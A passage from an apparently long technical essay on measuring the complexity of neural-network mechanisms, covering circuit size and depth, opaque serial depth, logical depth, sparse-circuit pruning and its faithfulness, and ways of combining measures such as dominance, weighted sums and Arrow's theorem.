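They then separated the information that either head provides alone from synergy, the information that only the two together provide. Heads in the middle layers had the most synergy relative to shared information, and ablating heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. This method ranks heads only by how they interact with other heads. It also covers only one token ahead and reduces each head's output, a long list of numbers, to a single strength.

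*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) introduces a measure for whole layers that is low for both memorised and random text. An added layer compresses the network's state at each token and predicts the compressed state from earlier ones. The score is the amount of information in each state that this prediction missed. In small networks, the score was high only when the network had to infer the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language from examples. The score also had a positive correlation with the description length of those rules, of 0.37 after controlling for how hard the tokens were to predict.

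In Llama 3.2 3B, unfamiliar novels and computer code scored higher than memorised software licences and shuffled words, but only when the extra layer was placed after layers 18 to 24. For mathematics problems, the score's correlation with difficulty was only 0.079. Random text that appears twice also scores high. Copying it is a simple procedure, but the network has to store the first copy to predict the second, which can take a lot of memory.

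## Counting a circuit's parts and its depth

Researchers can also measure a circuit's complexity by counting its nodes and edges, or the steps in its longest dependent chain. Unlike entropy, these counts don't require a probability distribution, but they do depend on what the researcher treats as a part or a step. Linguists have the same problem when they measure the depth of a sentence.

### Depth in sentences

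In a dependency tree, every word except the main verb is linked to the word it depends on. *Counting trees* (2025) gives the example "She stayed while I lit the fire". "Stayed" is at the top, "lit" depends on "stayed", "fire" on "lit", and "the" on "fire". This is the longest path, and it has three links, so the tree has a height of 3. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025), a study of role-playing games written by a language model, uses a similar count as a sign of complex syntax.

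The tree's height varies with the rules for drawing it. In Universal Dependencies (UD), the scheme behind this example, "while" depends on "lit". A rival scheme called SUD puts "while" between "stayed" and "lit", which makes the tree one link taller. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) tested how accurately researchers could recover each kind of tree from a language model's activations. UD trees seemed easier to recover, but largely because they are generally lower.

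Linguists also count levels of embedding. These two sentences describe the same events, and both have two levels:

- The cook praised the waiter who served the guest who complained.
- The guest whom the waiter whom the cook praised served complained.

In the first sentence, each new clause comes at the end. In the second, each clause interrupts the one around it, so a reader has to remember three people before reaching a verb. Fred Karlsson, a linguist at the University of Helsinki, studied 119 real sentences with more than one such interruption, from seven European languages. The written ones never went beyond three levels, and speakers hardly ever used more than one. Clauses at the end of a sentence can go a little deeper. *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, also by Karlsson, reports that people avoid going beyond three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones, and that each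 further level is about seven times rarer. The second sentence is therefore harder because of how much the reader has to remember along the way, not just because of the number of levels.

### Steps, layers and paths in a network

The depth of a circuit could mean the number of layers it crosses, the number of operations it performs in sequence, or the length of the longest path in a graph of which nodes influence which. These can differ a lot. For example, a neuron in the first layer can write to the residual stream, and an attention head ten layers later can read the result directly. That circuit crosses ten layers but performs only two operations.

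Counting layers is also ambiguous. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether rescaling the activations is a layer of its own, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple multiplication by weights. They avoid the problem by breaking the network into operations with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a function f is then

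depth(f) = min over graphs C of (longest path in C)

where C runs over all graphs of such operations that compute f and are not unreasonably large. Without the size limit, one could replace almost any network with a huge table of answers, which is large but fairly shallow.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its simple function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, all at the same time (one step), adds them in pairs (two steps), and applies its function (one step). The output takes three more steps, one to multiply and two to add. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps, although most people would say the network has two or three layers.

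Finding the shallowest possible graph is usually too hard, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one graph that works. This gives an upper limit on the minimum depth, just as the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on how small the file can be made. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they got 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest at the maximum text length. Their automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

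A whole network can have more weights than another but less depth. The team ran the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many blocks of neurons and uses a few of them for each token. This model had 91 billion weights and a depth of 4,096, while the Gemma model with one billion weights had a depth of 5,728. The blocks run in parallel, so adding more of them adds many weights but hardly any depth.

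Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use nearly the same definition, but they count any function of two numbers as one step. For a standard transformer, they get approximately

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of residual channels, S is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers, 4,096 channels and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 2,624. Doubling the number of layers doubles this depth, while doubling the number of channels raises it by only 5%. Depth is therefore closely correlated with layer count in the open models examined, and has grown slowly even as models have become much larger.

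The number still depends on what counts as a step. By this formula, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of about 2,000, less than half of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. A long path can also consist of trivial work. Sheffield and colleagues found an unusually high depth per layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro because some of its operations take many successive steps but very little computing power. They consider this a flaw in their definition. Ranking mechanisms by longest path would have the same flaw, since one long chain of minor adjustments could put a mechanism at the top.

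### Why the number of layers limits depth

A transformer runs through its layers once to produce each token. Later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones during that run, so a mechanism can't use more layers in sequence than the network contains.

This matters for tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a text says who everyone's manager is, and the question is who manages the manager of Anna's manager. The network has to look up the first name before it can look up the second. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence to a sufficiently long prompt if

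H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the prompt. The result is important because it does not rely on any unproved assumption, but the prompts it requires are enormous. If the left side is 1,000 and the network has two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so n must be at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem shows that a limit exists without showing where it lies for real models.

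*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that, for transformers with fixed numerical precision, adding a layer always makes some new problem solvable. In experiments, this theory closely predicted how many layers trained networks needed for problems with particular chains of dependence. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes the same limit on fixed-depth transformers using complexity theory. With limited precision, they can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that networks of simple gates can solve at constant depth and reasonable size.

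A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the last layer's result feeds back into the first layer. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any network of T logic gates if it writes T tokens of reasoning. A model with a depth of 4,490 steps per token could complete a chain of up to 4.49 million steps over a thousand tokens.

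Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of such a chain people can't read. Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through readable text. It stays at 4,490 in this example, but if the model fed its activations back into itself instead of words, all 4.49 million steps would count. The result can depend heavily on which points along the path are judged readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that writes a block of text by revising it up to 48 times. The model's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the drafts count as readable, and up to about 48 times if they don't.

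Researchers who rank mechanisms face a similar choice. A model that multiplies two long numbers by writing out its work may use a shallow mechanism for each digit and a very deep one for the whole answer. The depth of "the multiplication mechanism" is undefined until researchers decide whether the written digits are part of it.

### Bennett's logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of depth for finished objects rather than for the computations that networks perform. An object has high *logical depth* if it contains evidence of a long computation. Coin flips and simple repetition are shallow by this measure too, while the digits of pi may be deep.

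Running time alone would not separate these cases, because a program that stores the whole object and prints it is always fast. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) therefore includes program length in the definition of depth. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A program that stores a million decimal digits of pi takes up about 3.3 million bits, and almost all of it is compressible, because a short instruction to calculate the digits could replace the list. A program that stores and prints a series of coin flips is also fast but has nothing to compress, so the flips are shallow. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are deep, so someone might still find a program that is both short and fast.

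Bennett also shows that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. Copying an object or adding random digits to it therefore has little effect on its depth, though random digits can make its description much longer. This property is useful in a measure of mechanisms, because a mechanism shouldn't rank higher just because someone has added useless parts to it.

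But the definition measures how long an object takes to make, while researchers usually want to know how much a mechanism does when it runs. Training takes a very long time, so trained weights could be deep even if the mechanism they contain has a single step. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it causes a long computation when a computer runs it. An ambitious object can be shallow, or even random. A circuit with many successive steps is closer to ambitious than to deep.

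Logical depth is also hard to calculate. Proving that an object is deep can take exponential work, and no method can prove that an object is shallow. Logical depth also counts every step a machine takes, whereas circuit depth counts only steps that must happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes seven steps on Bennett's measure, even when a network could do it in three parallel steps.

### Training networks to have small circuits

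Gao and colleagues, who use counting most directly, trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a network has few connections, so it can't easily spread its computation over many parts.

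They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. The tasks include closing strings, counting brackets, and tracking whether a variable contains a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave each node a switch and trained the switches to minimize both the errors and the number of nodes left on. A switched-off node stayed at its average activation over the training text. The circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability on the right answer. For each network and task, the researchers ran 256 rounds of this search with different settings.

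The reported number of edges is a geometric mean over the tasks, a kind of average suited to ratios. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100. The sparse networks and ordinary, dense ones differ roughly 16-fold on this measure. The sparse networks can be much wider, so each edge takes more bits to identify, but even a thousand times as many weights would add only about ten bits per edge. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network in place badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits contained something the network needed.

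Other studies give mixed evidence on whether sparse weights make a network simpler. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* looked for short explanations of individual weights that hold on all kinds of text. It found them for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse networks and 5–9% in two dense ones. This supports Gao and colleagues without relying on their circuits. But *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing weights from an image model after training divided its weights, but not its computation, into clearer modules. Removing weights after training is a different procedure, but the result is a reason not to treat a count of weights as a measure of what the network does with them.

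### Comparing two circuits

The circuit that closes a string starts with two neurons in layer 0. One is active for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. That value determines which closing mark the network writes.

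The circuit that counts brackets starts with the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the network. An opening bracket's embedding marks the bracket in three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 averages these marks over the text so far, so its output is higher inside nested lists. A head in layer 4 compares that output with a threshold, which determines whether the network closes one list or two.

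Gao and colleagues used this account to predict mistakes. If the circuit relies on an average, a very long list should dilute the count, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both kinds of input caused the complete network to make mistakes. These results are better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the team had not used those inputs to find it.

| | Closing a string | Counting brackets |
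|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 12 | 7 |
| Edges | 9 | 4 |
| Steps in the paper's description | 2 | 3 |
| Steps after the embedding | 2 | 2 |
| Last layer used | 10 | 4 |
| Edges between the main components and the whole network | 41 | 283 |

The paper counts the embedding as a step only for the bracket circuit, and by that count neither circuit dominates the other. But the string circuit also needs the embeddings of the quotation marks. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), lists four steps for the string circuit, including the encoding of the marks at the start and the prediction at the end. Counting the embedding for both circuits or for neither gives them the same depth. The string circuit then dominates the bracket circuit, although Gao and colleagues call bracket counting the more complex task.

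A finer unit would break the tie. If each operation can have only two inputs, averaging over 256 tokens takes eight rounds of addition. The bracket circuit is then deeper again, since it has two attention heads in a row, while the string circuit has one head after a layer of neurons with very few inputs. Counting the layers crossed gives the opposite order, because the string circuit runs from layer 0 to layer 10.

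Gao and colleagues also simplified the bracket circuit by hand, which affects the comparison more than the choice of unit does. In the original circuit, attention in layer 3 amplified the count, and neurons in layer 7 helped turn the result into a prediction. The team considered these parts redundant, removed them and rescaled two of the remaining activations to compensate. To check this, they replaced each part's output with a simple linear formula, which raised the network's loss only about a fifth as much as setting the output to zero did.

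The simplification makes the algorithm easier to understand, but it removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Counting these, the bracket circuit has at least 66 nodes and four steps after the embedding. That makes it larger and deeper than the string circuit, which agrees with the team's view of the two tasks. The team also removed some nodes from the string circuit by hand, but describes this kind of rescaling only for brackets.

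The circuits also come from different networks. The network that counts brackets has *attention sinks*, which allow a head to attend to almost nothing, and the comparison with a threshold relies on one of these sinks. Some of the difference in circuit size could therefore come from the networks rather than the tasks. To rank the tasks, researchers would need both circuits from the same network, with the same rule for removing parts.

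### A circuit for a nonsense task

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and supervises AI safety research, repeated the main experiments on networks trained on short stories. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark. Sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense network on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

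The researcher then changed the first task so that the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No network would learn this from stories, yet the pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes. The difference in size suggests that the method detects something real, but its success on the made-up task means that a small, accurate circuit doesn't show that the network ever performed the task.

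Other circuits worked differently from the networks they came from. In the full network, one attention head attended to the earlier name to determine the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no parts for directing attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were almost inactive except at names. In the question task, one node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned circuit but not in the full network.

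The results also varied between runs. In the task with two names, the pronoun has to match the first name, as in "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The researcher pruned with examples in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full network was right on 81% of those examples, so it must have largely used the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the required accuracy, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender examples. Méloux and colleagues had already found many valid circuits in tiny networks, but the circuits here also gave different answers from one another.

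### Why a search for small circuits can mislead

In most of these experiments, the researcher set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher had switched to zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, but later doubted that decision. With averages, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes instead of about 10. This tenfold difference is not much smaller than the 16-fold difference between dense and sparse networks. The replication shows how much the choice of ablation can change a count, but because most of it used a different ablation, it is not direct evidence that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong.

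Gao and colleagues considered whether replacing ablated activations with averages might mislead them. They acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the activations with values from other texts. But they argued that putting a network into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is probably true when the ablated nodes are chosen at random, but a pruning program tries a huge number of combinations and keeps those that perform well, so it can find the rare ones in which ablation helps.

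One such route is the rescaling of activations before the final prediction. Pruning makes the residual stream weaker, and the network automatically scales it back up. A few nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer can then have a much larger effect than they had in the full network. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. This didn't solve the whole problem, because in the task with two names, the new circuits did better on same-gender examples in a large network but worse in a smaller one.

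One of the developers of parameter decomposition suggested a more general explanation in a comment on the replication. In a large network, a search can usually find important nodes whose effects cancel out, and ablate just enough of them to produce almost any result. Suppose that after a woman's name, one node adds 4 points to the score for "when" and another subtracts 4, so the full network does not raise the score. If the search keeps the first node and ablates the second, the remaining circuit raises the score for "when" and appears to perform the nonsense task.

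The proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen by an adversary that looks for failures, rather than all of them at once. In the example, the second node would be on in about half of the random trials, and the preference for "when" would disappear. A search that required circuits to pass this test could not return the first node alone as a circuit. Adversarial parameter decomposition relies on the same idea.

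The developer's group makes the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, instead of a new one for each input, to stop it from exploiting noise. The replication proposes finding a good test of faithfulness, building it into the pruning method, and then checking whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

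## Combining several measures into one ranking

By the published counts, the circuit that closes strings has nine edges and two steps, and the circuit that counts brackets has four edges and three steps. They are a convenient example because the first circuit is larger and the second is deeper, though the counts depend on how Gao and colleagues simplified the circuits and which steps they included. Some ways of combining the two measures assume very little but leave this pair unordered, while those that order every pair need more assumptions.

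### How many pairs dominance orders

Dominance needs no common unit. It doesn't even need meaningful distances, since replacing every edge count with its logarithm, or with its place in a list, leaves the dominance order unchanged. The drawback is that it orders few pairs. Suppose there are k unrelated measures without ties. Mechanism A then scores higher than mechanism B on all of them with probability (½)ᵏ, and B scores higher than A on all of them equally often, so

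P(one dominates the other) = 2 · (½)ᵏ = 2^(1−k)

This is 50% for two measures, 25% for three and 0.2% for ten.

Dominance orders more pairs if the measures are correlated. *Kendall's tau* (τ) is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With two measures, dominance orders exactly the pairs in the first group, which make up (1 + τ)/2 of the total, as Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) point out in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. With three measures, the share is

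(1 + τ₁₂ + τ₁₃ + τ₂₃) / 4

This is because either all three measures give a pair the same order, which raises all three taus, or one measure differs from the other two, which raises one tau and lowers two.

Foster and colleagues studied the Human Development Index, a United Nations score that combines health, education and income. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, the taus between these three measures were 0.55, 0.58 and 0.66, so the formula gives just under 70% as the share of country pairs that all three rank in the same order. A direct count gave 10,875 of 15,576 pairs, or 69.8%.

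Researchers usually report ordinary correlations instead of taus. For normally distributed measures with a correlation of ρ, *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) gives the conversion τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. The table shows the share of pairs that dominance would order if all the measures were equally correlated with each other.

| Correlation | Two measures | Three measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
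| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 78% |

With more than three measures, the pairwise correlations no longer determine the share of pairs that dominance orders, but one case is easy to work out. Suppose each of k measures is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, all with the same distribution, so that any two measures have a correlation of 0.5. A then dominates B if A's lead in the shared part exceeds its largest deficit in a separate part. This happens with probability 1/(k + 1), so dominance orders 2/(k + 1) of the pairs. For eight measures, the share is 22%, compared with 0.8% if they were unrelated.

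Dominance can order far fewer pairs when an index has many components. It ordered 6.5% of the pairs of countries in the Index of Economic Freedom, which has ten components, and 1.5% in a ten-component version of the Environmental Performance Index. When Foster and colleagues used a version of the latter that averages the same data into two components, the share rose to 47.4%. But calculating those averages requires choosing weights, so the increase did not come from dominance alone.

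A single pair of conflicting measures also limits how many pairs of mechanisms dominance can order. If edges and steps had a tau of −0.4 across a collection of circuits, dominance could order at most 30% of the pairs, whatever other measures the researchers added. Apart from ties, adding a measure can only remove orderings. It removes few if it closely tracks an existing measure, as node counts might track edge counts, but can remove many if it conflicts with the others. Anyone who dislikes an ordering can undo it by adding a measure on which the lower mechanism scores higher, so researchers should fix the list of measures before they see the scores.

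### Weighted sums

A weighted sum of the measures ranks every pair of items, apart from ties. Researchers first need to put the measures on similar scales, which they can do simply by dividing each score by that measure's highest score in the sample.

| | Edges | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9/9 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Counting brackets | 4/9 = 0.44 | 3/3 = 1 |

If edges have weight w and steps have weight 1 − w, the string circuit ranks higher when

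w + ⅔(1 − w) > (4/9)w + (1 − w)

This simplifies to w > 0.375, so the string circuit ranks higher if edges carry more than 37.5% of the weight, and the bracket circuit ranks higher if they carry less.

Equal weights rank the string circuit first, by 0.83 to 0.72. They still reflect a choice about how many edges one step is worth, which on these scales is three. The string circuit has five more edges and one fewer step, so it ranks first whenever one step is worth fewer than five edges. If the weight on edges is lowered to 0.375, one step is worth exactly five edges and the circuits tie.

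Foster and colleagues measure how easily a change of weights could reverse a comparison:

r* = lead / (lead + largest deficit)

The lead is the difference between the two weighted sums at the starting weights. The largest deficit is the furthest the leading object trails on any single scaled measure. With equal weights, the string circuit leads by 0.11 and trails by 0.33 on steps, so r* is 0.25. The weights can therefore move a quarter of the way from equality towards any extreme before the order reverses. A quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0 is 0.375, as before.

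A small lead can hold under any choice of weights. On the Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by about the same amount. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three components, so no choice of weights could reverse their order, and r* was 1. Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, and r* for that pair was only 0.14. Moving five percentage points of weight from education and another five from income to health would put Canada ahead. Across all the countries, 91.8% of comparisons had an r* of at least 0.25.

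Foster and colleagues prove that one object's weighted sum is at least as high as another's under every set of weights exactly when it scores at least as high on every measure. The dominance order therefore contains only the comparisons that hold for every choice of weights.

### Why standardised scores depend on the sample

Researchers often standardise measures instead, as Bentz and colleagues did with languages. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the order of two circuits, but dividing by the standard deviation sets the exchange rate. With equal weights, one step is worth

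(standard deviation of edges) / (standard deviation of steps)

edges. Both standard deviations depend on which circuits are in the sample. The next table standardises the string and bracket circuits first by themselves and then with one of two invented circuits.

| Third circuit | Standard deviation of edges | Standard deviation of steps | One step is worth | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 edges | neither |
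| 5 edges, 7 steps | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 edge | closing a string |
| 59 edges, 4 steps | 24.8 | 0.8 | about 30 edges | counting brackets |

The string and bracket circuits are the same in every row. A deep third circuit makes differences in depth look small, and a large one does the same for size. Without a third circuit, two circuits that two measures rank in opposite orders always tie, because standardising turns every score into 1 or −1.

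Dividing by the maximum has the same problem. If the sample includes the circuit with 59 edges and four steps, equal weights put the bracket circuit ahead. A fixed reference collection of circuits would stop the ranking from changing whenever someone adds a circuit, but the choice of collection would then determine how many edges a step is worth. Stating that rate directly is clearer.

### When a common factor means something

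Another option is to let the data determine the weights. If several measures rise and fall together, they may all reflect one underlying quantity, called a common factor:

mᵢ = aᵢ · f + eᵢ

Here f is the factor, aᵢ is how strongly measure i depends on it, and eᵢ is the part of the measure that is unrelated to it. Researchers often look for one with principal component analysis, as Çöltekin and Rama did for morphology. If k standardised measures all have a correlation of r with one another, and r is positive, the first component (the best single weighted sum) captures

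(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

of the variation. Eight unrelated measures would give 12.5%, and eight with a correlation of 0.45 would give about 52%, the figure that the published morphology correlations imply.

The method always returns a first component, whether or not the measures share a cause, and the component depends on which measures researchers include. Suppose they use three measures of size, each correlated at 0.9 with the other two, and one measure of depth that is uncorrelated with all three. The first component then captures 70% of the variation and gives depth a weight of zero. Depth may still matter, but it gets no weight because the researchers included three measures of size and only one of depth.

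If larger circuits tend to be shallower, edges and steps are negatively correlated, and their first principal component adds points for one and subtracts points for the other. It may still describe well how the circuits vary, but it doesn't measure complexity. Foster and colleagues reject weights from principal components because they are hard to interpret.

A common factor is more convincing if there is a reason for the measures to be correlated. For example, a head that memorises more phrases probably needs a longer description, and its weights have less freedom to vary, which raises the local learning coefficient. If both measures rose with the number of memorised phrases in several networks, researchers could reasonably interpret their common factor as the amount of stored information. They would have no reason to call it complexity in general, because a head can store many phrases and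 still use them in a single step.

### Arrow's theorem applied to criteria

If researchers don't trust the distances between scores, they might use only the order of the mechanisms on each measure, as a voting system uses only the voters' preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can fail to produce a ranking when it is applied to language models. On the formal logic questions of a 57-subject test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote among the three measures therefore produces a cycle, in which each model loses to one of the others. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures for such cycles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

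Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. In a history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus therefore lost a place on speed and fell below GPT-3.5 overall. Adding one model caused such a reversal in 44 subjects.

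The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting system can avoid all such problems. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to scientific theories. The theories are the candidates, and the criteria scientists judge them by, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, are the voters. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that there is no unique algorithm for choosing a theory, because two scientists could weigh these criteria differently without either being irrational. Okasha asks whether any acceptable algorithm exists.

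For mechanisms and complexity measures, Arrow's four conditions on a rule would be:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a ranking however the measures order the mechanisms.
- **Weak Pareto.** If A scores higher than B on every measure, A ranks above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single measure always decides, so that a higher score on it guarantees a higher rank.

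By the theorem, if there are at least three mechanisms, no rule that ranks them all can meet all four conditions, which implies that no rule is acceptable. Okasha points out that this is nearly the opposite of the problem Kuhn saw, which was that there were too many acceptable rules.

The case of two measures shows why. Suppose circuit A has more edges than circuit B but fewer steps, and the rule ranks A at least as high as B. Let a third circuit, C, have fewer edges than either, and more steps than A but fewer than B. B has more edges and more steps than C, so it must rank above C. A must then rank above C too, even though C has more steps than A. Repeating the argument with other circuits shows that the circuit with more edges ranks higher whenever the two measures disagree, so edges are a dictator. If the rule instead ranks B above A, a similar argument makes steps the dictator.

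A rule that used the actual counts could avoid this. It could put A first if A had 500 more edges and one step fewer, and put B first if A had one more edge and ten steps fewer. A rule that uses only the order on each measure has to treat these cases alike. Dominance also uses only the order and satisfies all four conditions, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't rank every pair.

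### Escapes that still use only the order

Okasha considers several ways to avoid the impossibility result. One is to compare only two theories at a time, since majority voting can't produce a cycle with two candidates, but researchers who rank mechanisms usually have more than two. Another is to accept a dictator, a single criterion that decides the ranking, and use the other criteria only to break ties. Mechanisms could be ranked by depth first and then by size, but a circuit with one extra step would then outrank a shallower one with thousands more edges. Okasha notes that fit to the data is also a poor choice of dictator for theories, because a theory that fits noisy data too closely makes worse predictions. Choosing only the best theory, instead of ranking them all, leads to similar impossibility results under reasonable conditions.

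Researchers may also be able to drop the first condition, because some combinations of rankings never occur. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works well if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are from the model it ranks highest. Of the 3,486 sets of models and measures they tested, 1,426 produced rankings with this property in all 57 subjects. Researchers could run the same check on mechanisms, but they would have to repeat it whenever they added a mechanism.

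Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives a more basic reason to reject the first condition. How well a theory fits the data depends on the data, but its simplicity doesn't. If one theory is simpler than another, no data could reverse that order, so a rule for combining the rankings doesn't need to handle the reverse. For seven theories and two criteria, the first condition requires a rule to cover more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In Morreau's simplified model of science, at most 511 of them can occur.

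Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but replies that an impossibility can remain even when many combinations are excluded. John Weymark partly settled the question for two criteria, one of them fixed. If neither criterion has ties, some rules satisfy the remaining conditions, but any three theories include at least one pair whose order a single criterion decides.

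Morreau's objection applies even more strongly to finished circuits, because their edge counts and depths are fixed. For a given set of circuits, measured in a given way, only one combination of rankings is possible. But Morreau also proves a related impossibility that would apply to a large and varied collection of circuits. Suppose a rule has to be *neutral*, meaning that if A and B compare on every measure just as C and D do, the rule must order both pairs the same way. If the collection includes every possible pattern among three objects, no neutral rule can rank all of it and also satisfy weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Neutrality is a reasonable demand on a general measure of complexity, because without it an extra step could outweigh extra edges in one pair of circuits but not in another pair with the same pattern.

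Other replies question what a rational choice requires. Bradley avoids Okasha's conclusion with a more nuanced view of scientific rationality. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously the role Kuhn gave to subjective judgement. For mechanisms, the main subjective judgement is how many edges a step is worth. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding the impossibility with shared verbal grades. If researchers called both nine edges and three steps "moderate", for instance, they could compare scores across the two measures. But they would have to choose cut-off points for the grades, which is another way of setting an exchange rate between edges and steps.

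### Escapes that use more than the order

Okasha's preferred way to avoid Arrow's result comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that the result depends on how little information the rule receives. The table shows what happens when each measure has its own scale of a given type and the rule must still satisfy versions of Arrow's four conditions.

| Type of scale | What researchers may change freely | Example | Does the impossibility remain? |
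|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | everything except the order | fruitfulness of a theory | yes |
| Interval | the unit and the zero | temperature in Celsius | yes |
| Ratio, never negative | the unit | length | no |
| Absolute | nothing | number of adjustable parameters | no |

Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that scientific criteria are rarely comparable enough to avoid the impossibility this way, and that they would have to share a scale to be comparable. Okasha agrees that criteria often aren't comparable enough, but shows that they don't need a shared scale. If simplicity and fit each have a natural zero, we can meaningfully say that one theory is 10% simpler than another but fits the data 15% worse. Tsui and Weymark proved that such percentage comparisons are enough to avoid the impossibility, as long as no score can be negative.

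Edge counts, step counts and description lengths all have natural zeros, so this escape is open to researchers who rank mechanisms. They can use a product instead of a sum:

complexity = edgesᵃ · steps^(1−a)

The string circuit has 2.25 times as many edges as the bracket circuit, and the bracket circuit has 1.5 times as many steps. Since 2.25 is the square of 1.5, the string circuit ranks higher if a is above ⅓. Changing the units or adding a third circuit to the sample doesn't affect this result.

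Each measure needs the right zero point, though. Counting the final prediction as an extra step in both circuits would give them three and four steps, and the threshold for a would fall from 0.33 to 0.26. A product is also a poor choice for measures that can be zero. An attention head that always attends to the previous token has an attention entropy of zero, so its product would be zero however many edges it had. Some estimates of the local learning coefficient are negative, which rules out a product.

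The product gets around Arrow's theorem, but Kuhn's problem remains, because every value of a between 0 and 1 gives a different acceptable rule. Okasha reaches the same conclusion about theories, and adds that further arguments might single out one rule in particular cases. An example is Bayesian statistics, which multiplies a theory's prior probability (how plausible it is before the evidence) by the probability it gives to the evidence. In bits, this becomes

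−log₂(prior · likelihood) = −log₂(prior) − log₂(likelihood)

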